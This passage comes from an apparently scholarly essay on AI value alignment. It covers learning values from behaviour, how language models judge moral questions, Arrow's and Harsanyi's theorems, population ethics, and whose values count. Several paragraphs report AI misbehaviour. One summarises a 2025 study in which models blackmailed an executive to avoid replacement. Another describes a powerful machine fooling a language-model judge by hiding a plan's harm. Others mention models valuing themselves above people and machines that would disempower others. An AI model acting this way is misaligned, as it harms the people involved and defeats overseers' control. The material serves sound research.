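Petersen supports the first step with the philosopher Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. To save a little money on anaesthetic, she books a painful operation for next Tuesday. But she knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her there. She is working against her future self, and Petersen doubts that she is a single agent.

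The third step is the weakest. A machine may well need to know what its designers wanted in order to interpret a vague instruction, but that doesn't mean it must adopt their other goals, let alone everyone's. Natural selection shaped human desires, and people who understand this still use contraceptives. The fourth step also has a problem, because a machine can make conflicting goals fit together by discarding most of them. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible could be perfectly coherent.

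Petersen makes only modest claims for the argument. It doesn't apply to a machine whose goal is simple enough to program exactly, and he puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. The chance that an argument is right falls quickly as steps are added. For example, six independent steps that are each 82 per cent likely to be right have about a 30 per cent chance of all being right. By 2020 he was calling the comfort his paper offered "pretty cold".

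In the later paper, Petersen suggests giving a machine several simple rewards that it must blend into one complex value. He compares this to the economist Howard Raiffa's choice between jobs at Harvard and Columbia. Petersen invents scores that give Harvard 7 for research, 8 for comfort and 4 for culture, and Columbia 5, 6 and 9. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 67 to 61, but with weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 69 to 61. Petersen thinks that people agonise over such choices because some weightings really are better for them than others. If so, a machine has something to learn, but it must still find the right weights, and more than one set may be coherent.

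### What language models know

In December 2022, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell was still doubtful about learning values from behaviour. According to the Santa Fe Institute (2022), she wrote that notions such as kindness are much more complex and context-dependent than anything machines had learned through inverse reinforcement learning. Large language models have since learned a good deal about such notions by predicting text instead. This is close to what Hibbard's analogy suggested, since the models learn statistically from large samples of human writing, much of it about right and wrong.

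Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. Ratings can correlate highly and still differ, as Matthew Grizzard and colleagues stressed in a 2025 paper, *ChatGPT does not replicate human moral judgments*. For example, suppose people rate three actions at −3, −1 and 2, and a model rates them at −1.5, 0.5 and 3.5. The correlation is perfect, but the model approves of the second action and people don't. Averages also hide disagreement between people, which matters when a machine has to serve all of them.

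Models are less reliable when they give moral advice. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several models with people and found that the models favoured doing nothing in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. A model with this bias might answer "no" both when someone asks whether to report a colleague and when she asks whether to keep quiet. The researchers traced these biases to the training that turns a model into a chatbot, so a model may represent human judgements more accurately than its advice suggests.

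In *Utility Engineering*, also from 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked whether models have consistent preferences. They had models choose between many pairs of outcomes, then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the choices. More capable models made more consistent choices, which a utility function fitted better. But some models had disturbing preferences, such as valuing lives in certain countries more than lives in others, or valuing themselves above some people. If these results are right, they count against Petersen's hope, because the models became more coherent without becoming reliably ethical.

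It is uncertain how much the results reveal about the models. A model that has to choose between two outcomes can't rate them equally, so a slight habit of wording may look like a preference. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, another 2025 paper, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that the cultural preferences models expressed were unstable when the format of the question changed. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem also applies here, since a researcher who fits a utility function to a model's choices must assume which choices are mistakes.

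In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued on the website LessWrong that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people, and that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had expected this to be much harder. Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values. In his view, the difficult part was getting a machine to pursue those values, and a model's ability to predict human judgements does not achieve that.

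The 2012 exchange between Muehlhauser and Hibbard partly supports each side. Muehlhauser said that capability is not motivation, a distinction Yudkowsky's reply depends on. But he also told Hibbard that people might have to solve large parts of philosophy first, because he could not explain to a machine words whose meaning he didn't know himself. Nobody has solved those problems, yet language models use words such as "harm" and "person" much as people do in ordinary cases, so Hibbard was nearer the truth on that point. The models' success is weaker evidence about unusual cases, where people have written little and agree less.

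More direct evidence shows that a model can identify an action as wrong and still take it. In *Agentic Misalignment*, from 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere gave 16 models access to email in fictional companies. Some of the emails revealed that the company planned to replace the model, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Models from every developer in the study sometimes did something harmful, such as blackmailing the executive, and some noted in their reasoning that this was unethical before going ahead. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals and knew of no such cases in real use, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in practice.

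A designer might try to connect the two by rewarding a more powerful machine whenever a language model approves of its plans. The machine would then have a reason to look for plans that the model wrongly approves of, or to describe a harmful plan in a way that hides the harm. Even if the model misjudged only one plan in 10,000, the machine could still find one of those plans.

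## Whose values should count, and how should they be combined?

People want different things, so even a machine with an exact description of each person's values would still have to act for all of them at once. Its designers would have to make three choices. They could use the values people have now or the ones people would have under better conditions. They could take their standard from human beings or look for one that suits any mind. And they could settle conflicts by averaging, by acting only where people agree, or by applying a principle.

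| Proposal | Present or idealised values | Human or universal standard | How it settles conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard's second design | Present, with updates | Human | Averaging, with extra weight on low ratings |
| Yudkowsky's CEV | Idealised | Human | Agreement |
| Goertzel, 2004 | Neither: Goertzel chose the values | Universal | Principle: joy, growth and choice |
| Goertzel, 2010 | Present | Human | Averaging: the consistent summary closest to people's views |
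| Waser | Present | Universal | Principle: cooperation |
| Muehlhauser and Helm | Idealised | Human | Left open |

A designer could combine these answers in other ways, for example by averaging the ratings that better-informed versions of Hibbard's modelled people would give.

### Ratings without a common unit

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives each person a utility function but no common unit for comparing two people's utilities. If we multiply all of Ben's utilities by the same positive number, or add the same amount to each, his preferences stay the same, even among gambles. But the multiplication can change what a machine does when it adds his utilities to Ann's.

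Suppose a town can build either a library or a pool:

| | Library | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **Total** | **1.4** | **1.1** |
| Ben, rescaled | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| **Total with Ben rescaled** | **1.0** | **1.3** |

Each of Ben's new ratings is four times the old one, minus 1.9. He prefers the pool under both pairs of ratings, and none of his choices could show which pair is right. Yet the machine builds the library if it uses the first pair and the pool if it uses the second.

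Hibbard's limits of 0 and 1 do not prevent this, because both pairs lie between them. He accepts that ratings are subjective, but prefers them because an objective measure would depend on rules and on other people's judgement, which may be ambiguous or corrupt. That is a good reason not to let officials decide how happy Ben is, but the ratings still lack a common unit.

A stricter rule would set everyone's worst possible future at 0 and their best at 1. A person's influence would then depend on which futures are possible. Suppose Ben learns that a new technology could give him a future ten times as far above his worst as his old best was. The gap between the pool and the library shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02 on his scale. He wants the pool as much as before but has a tenth of the influence, while Ann, who has no interest in the technology, keeps all of hers.

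People also have a reason to exaggerate. If Ben knows that ratings guide the machine, he can give the library 0 and the pool 1. A machine that accurately predicts his answers will predict the exaggeration too.

The main theoretical argument for adding utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, it requires that every person, and the machine, satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. It also requires them to share the same beliefs about what is likely to happen, and the machine to prefer one outcome to another whenever everybody does. The machine's utility function must then have the form

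*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*x*)

where *U*₁ to *U*ₙ are the people's utility functions and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are fixed weights. Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining someone who has an equal chance of turning out to be anyone. But giving Ben a weight of 4 has the same effect as quadrupling his ratings, so "equal" has no clear meaning until somebody chooses a unit.

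Hibbard's rule departs from this form because it applies the function *f* to each rating before averaging, so the machine can act against everyone's preference. Suppose everyone rates their future at 0.5, and a coin toss would change everyone's rating to 0.9 or everyone's to 0.12. If the ratings are true utilities, everyone prefers the toss, because its expected value is 0.51. With *f*(*x*) = *x*(3 − *x*)/2, the machine scores the toss at about 0.56 and the present at 0.625, so it refuses the toss. A designer who wants to use such a function to favour people with low ratings may have to accept such cases.

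### Arrow's theorem

A designer who doubts that utilities are comparable could use only people's rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which he published in 1950, limits what this can achieve. Suppose there are at least three options, and people may rank them in any order. A rule that turns their rankings into a single ranking for society might reasonably meet four conditions:

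- Society's ranking covers every option and never goes round in a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person always gets their way.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four. Majority voting fails the first. If one person ranks library, pool, park, a second ranks pool, park, library, and a third ranks park, library, pool, then majorities prefer the library to the pool, the pool to the park, and the park to the library.

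The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, fails the third condition. Suppose three people rank library, pool, car park and two rank pool, car park, library. First place earns two points and second place earns one, so the pool wins with 7 points to the library's 6. If the town drops the car park, which nobody ranked first, the library wins by three votes to two. Chatbot developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose between a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that this method, applied to many people's choices, is equivalent to a Borda count.

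Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, thinks Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI. He attributes the theorem to the assumption that one person's preferences can't be compared with another's and to the need to give voters no reason to lie, though the second belongs to a related theorem about voting. Hibbard and Waser avoid Arrow's result by adding up numbers, but they then have to defend the scales behind those numbers.

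CEV avoids it differently. The machine does nothing where people's wishes fail to cohere, so it doesn't need a complete ranking. But because Yudkowsky lets a few people with strong wishes outweigh many with weak ones, he too needs a way to compare strength of feeling. Goertzel's 2010 method compares whole sets of beliefs, so people's opinions about the car park may affect whether the town gets a pool. His 2004 principle does not start from anyone's rankings, so the theorem does not apply to it.

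### Populations of different sizes

A common unit would still not be enough for a machine whose actions affect how many people exist. If it maximises total welfare, it will prefer a trillion people with a welfare of 1, whose lives are barely worth living, to ten billion with a welfare of 90. If it maximises average welfare, it may prefer adding one miserable person to adding many moderately happy ones. Suppose ten people have a welfare of 100. Adding a hundred people at 50 would lower the average to about 55, while adding one tortured person at −100 would lower it only to about 82.

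Eckersley draws on the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy all our strong intuitions about such cases. The simplest of these proofs compares four worlds:

1. A million people have a welfare of 90.
2. The million have a welfare of 91, and a vast number of others have a welfare of 1. Everyone in the first world is better off and the new lives are worth living, so this world is at least as good as the first.
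3. Everyone has a welfare of 2. If the added group is large enough, this gain in equality makes the world at least as good as the second.
4. Everyone has a welfare of 3, which is better than 2.

The fourth world must therefore be better than the first. But everyone's life in the fourth world is barely worth living, and it seems that some world of very happy people must be at least as good as any world like that. If the first world is that happy world, it must be both worse than the fourth and at least as good. A utility function gives each world a number, and one number can't be both lower than another and at least as high, so every utility function breaks at least one of the four conditions.

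Learning the function from people doesn't help, since the people who train the machine have the same conflicting intuitions. Hibbard's design is open to this objection even though it counts only the people on its list, because those people rate futures with different populations and the design ranks all those futures by their average ratings.

Eckersley concludes that a machine making important decisions about people's lives should not have a fixed utility function. He would have it either treat some outcomes as incomparable or assign probabilities to claims about which outcome is better. Uncertainty can't remove the conflict between the conditions, but it can divide the chance of a violation among them. Any consistent ranking of the four worlds breaks at least one condition, so the probabilities of breaking each condition add up to at least 1. At least one of those probabilities must therefore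 be 25 per cent or more.

The machine could act when one option is clearly the most likely to be best, and ask for supervision otherwise. Eckersley also conjectures that a powerful machine whose goals are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, while one whose goals are uncertain will try this only against those who probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

Hibbard notes about Dewey's value learner that averaging several utility functions, weighted by their probabilities, produces another utility function. The machine then has a fixed ranking again, which breaks one of the conditions. Uncertainty therefore helps only if the machine responds to it by asking or holding back, and delay is sometimes harmful.

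Some philosophers would keep the fixed function and accept the vast population of barely happy people. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that answer into a machine now, because there is no political consensus on it.

### Preferences, interests and fair principles

So far, the argument has assumed that a machine should satisfy people's preferences. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whom Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss, distinguished six things it could follow instead of treating them all as "human values". Suppose a man who sleeps badly asks his machine for a drink:

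- **Instructions:** It brings the nearest liquid.
- **Intentions:** It brings whisky, which is what he meant.
- **Revealed preferences:** It brings two glasses, because he usually has a second.
- **Informed preferences:** It brings tea, because he would ask for tea if he knew that whisky was keeping him awake.
- **Interests:** It limits his drinking for the sake of his health, whether or not he would ever want that.
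- **Values:** It does what it morally ought to do, so it leaves the whisky alone if the bottle belongs to his flatmate.

People sometimes prefer what harms them, and some want to control or hurt others. Better information may not change this, since someone can know all the facts and still be cruel. The objection therefore applies to CEV as well as to proposals based on people's present values.

Preferences also adapt to circumstances. The economist Amartya Sen observed that people who have had few opportunities may learn to want less. This is a problem for Hibbard's extra weight on low ratings, because it favors people who are dissatisfied, and they may not be the ones who are deprived. Suppose a poor woman who expects little rates her future at 0.8, while a spoiled heir rates his at 0.2. With the same *f* as before, raising the heir's rating by 0.1 adds 0.125 to the machine's sum, while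 raising hers by 0.1 adds only 0.065.

Serving people's interests would avoid some of these faults, but the machine would still need a way to settle conflicts between people. Gabriel concluded that it should follow moral principles, and he looked for ones that people with different beliefs could all regard as fair. He did not want designers to look for the true moral theory, because even if they found it, they could not persuade everyone, and a powerful machine would impose it on those who disagreed.

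He considered three ways to find them. The first is to build on what people in different cultures already accept, such as human rights. Most people accept a right not to suffer violence, but this gives a machine little guidance. Rights to health care or education give more guidance but have less support. People may also agree only on the words. A 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines found common principles such as fairness, but interpretations of them differed, and few of the guidelines came from Africa or South and Central America.

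The second way is to ask what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel expected them to want safe machines, some human control, and perhaps a rule that AI must benefit the worst off. The third is to let people discuss and vote on the principles, though somebody must first decide who votes and how.

In 2004, Yudkowsky had also looked for a method that hostile groups could accept, but he wanted a machine to predict what people would decide. Gabriel wanted people themselves to endorse the principles, and to keep endorsing them after seeing them in use. Gabriel's approach gives people more control, but it also gives their present prejudices more influence, and he warned against tying AI too closely to current morality.

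### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and reject preferences as the foundation. They use "preferentist" to describe the views that people act more or less to satisfy their preferences, that being rational means maximising expected utility, and that a machine should satisfy the preferences of the person it serves or, if it serves many people, their combined preferences.

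They object that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from their reasons and values. Sometimes those values don't determine a preference. Suppose a woman can't decide between a career in law and one in music. If she valued them exactly equally, an extra £100 a year in law would lead her to choose it, but it doesn't. A utility function has to rank one career above the other or assign them equal value, and neither describes her view.

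The answers people give also depend on the question. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' examples, developers ask users whether they would enjoy a language model that could generate copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Their answers are evidence of what they would enjoy, but do not show that they think such a model would be fair to the writers. Adding up the answers would therefore be a mistake even if the developers had a perfect unit for it.

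Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that machines should follow norms suited to their roles. A good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what someone wants. It helps the woman understand law and music without deciding which is better for her, and it refuses to harm others on her behalf. Where machines affect many people, those people should negotiate the norms, much as societies settle the rules of the road. Many machines would serve different purposes, instead of one machine maximising humanity's combined preferences.

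They also give practical reasons against such a maximiser. Nobody could compute the best plan for the whole world, no developer has an incentive to build a perfectly impartial machine, and whoever controlled it would have enormous power. These objections apply most strongly to CEV and Hibbard's second design, and less to Goertzel and Pitt's later plan, in which people who disagree work out a shared position through discussion.

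But people may fail to agree on norms too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that rules are easier to agree on than a ranking of every outcome, and that people can use separate machines when those machines do little harm to others. For the remaining cases, they suggest norms that people would hypothetically agree to. This raises a problem that CEV also has, because someone must specify the conditions of the hypothetical agreement. If the strong bargain harder than the weak, the norms may simply reflect the power of the strong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the terms to be fair, but they leave open which account of fairness to use.

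*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which Zhi-Xuan and Gabriel wrote with Joe Edelman and others, extends this criticism to institutions and proposes "thick models of value". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that even methods meant to respect a plurality of views treat preferences as uniform and unchanging. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form preferences partly through their dealings with machines. A user may therefore be satisfied with a machine because it respects her or because it has led her to want what it provides. Hibbard tried to prevent the latter by having people judge the future as they are now, but the machine may already have influenced them by the next update.

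*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) rejects aggregated preferences even when people agree, because coherent and locally accepted preferences often lead societies into dysfunction and collapse. This position resembles Yudkowsky's hope that a machine would follow the people we wish we were. Both share the weakness that somebody must decide which of our wishes are aspirations and which are flaws.

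### The case for keeping preferences

The best defence of relying on preferences is that they can include much of what the critics want to add. People have preferences about fairness, about how others live and about which rules machines should follow, and a utility function can express these as long as they are complete and transitive. If the users in the copyright example care about writers, the developers should ask about that too. That would correct their mistake while still relying on preferences.

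Norms also need some authority. If nobody wanted machines to follow a norm, even after learning more and thinking it over, it would be hard to say why they should. Some choices are also urgent. A machine that allocates the last hospital bed can't put off choosing between two patients, even if their claims are incomparable, and a rule for choosing amounts to a ranking.

Hibbard argues that nobody can implement a proposal without first showing how to represent values as "numbers or symbols". In 2014, that was a fair objection to vague appeals to human complexity. It is weaker against Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who can point to language models trained to follow written principles.

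This defence answers the charge that preferences are necessarily selfish or shallow, but it doesn't determine which preferences to use when they change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a machine could aim at what someone would want with better information. But if a man comes to love a quiet life after years in a remote village, his new preferences may be no better or worse informed than his old ones, so a machine choosing between them needs another standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore treat preferences as evidence about what matters, and think satisfying them directly is reasonable only in narrow tasks such as buying groceries.

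### Future people, animals and digital minds

In Hibbard's formula, anyone outside his list of living humans counts only as far as the people on the list care about them. Hibbard argues that AI developers should represent the interests of all future humans, but the formula gives future humans no ratings of their own.

Suppose a hundred living people can use up a lake or preserve it. Using it up would raise each of their ratings of their own lives from 0.60 to 0.65, even counting their concern for their descendants. A thousand people not yet born would rate their lives at 0.3 without the lake and 0.7 with it. A machine that averages only the living people's ratings would use up the lake, while one that averages all 1,100 would preserve it. Eckersley warns that pooling the preferences of existing people could produce such a "dictatorship of the present". Including future people is difficult,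 however, because the machine could then raise the average by choosing who will exist.

Yudkowsky also starts from living humans, but he gives reasons for leaving out animals. In the Arbital article on CEV, he argues that we can care about animals' welfare without extrapolating their volitions, which might contain something horrible. He also argues that people who want to protect animals can use their own share of influence. Third, people who might otherwise fight over the machine could quickly agree to give every human a vote, because that is the obvious fair arrangement. Animals are not funding the project, and they can't stop it or resent their exclusion.

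The first two reasons are sensible precautions, but they protect animals only if enough people care about them. The third gives humans a reason to make peace with one another, but it doesn't show that animals matter less. It would also exclude people not yet born, who can't object either, and in an earlier century it might have excluded slaves. Some defenders of CEV on LessWrong accept that the rule is about power. They say humans have to reach an agreement because humans control what future machines will value. That may be a good prediction of what people will build, but it doesn't settle whether they should build it.

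Other critics would extrapolate the interests of every sentient being directly, to reduce the risk of suffering on a vast scale. They would have to decide how much each being counts. On a farm with three people and 30,000 hens, equal weight gives the hens 99.99 per cent of the total influence. If each hen counts for a ten-thousandth of a person, the hens and the people have equal influence. Hibbard lets parents answer for young children. A designer could similarly appoint guardians for hens, but a farmer and a vegetarian would give very different answers on their behalf.

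Whether humans can represent other animals depends partly on what humans would come to care about. In *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings*, Michael Dickens (2026) writes that he was once reasonably confident that extrapolated human values would include the welfare of all sentient beings, but is no longer sure what to think.

Digital minds raise the same copying problem that CEV faces. If machines' goals count equally with ours, as Waser wants, anyone who makes a million copies of a machine can outvote a city. Hibbard's consensus rule prevents this because the people on the list can refuse to admit the copies. But they can also refuse to admit a digital mind that suffers as much as they do, and that mind has no say in the decision.

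### What evidence could settle

Researchers could test some of the case for idealised values by giving people more information and time to argue, then checking whether their opinions converge and whether they still endorse their new opinions years later. If opinions stayed far apart, the machine would have little to do under CEV. But if someone's views changed, the experiment couldn't show whether the machine should follow their earlier views or their later ones.

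Evidence about brains and behaviour can help researchers judge whether hens feel pain. A machine's statement that it suffers is weak evidence if the machine learned to talk about suffering from human writing. If researchers found that hens felt nothing, the farm's three people would not wrong the hens by ignoring their interests. How much weight each hen should get would still be a moral question even if researchers found that hens suffer.

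Proofs such as Arrow's and Harsanyi's show which conditions for combining values can hold together, and experiments could show which rules for combining them people find acceptable. But neither can supply a common unit for comparing one person's values with another's.
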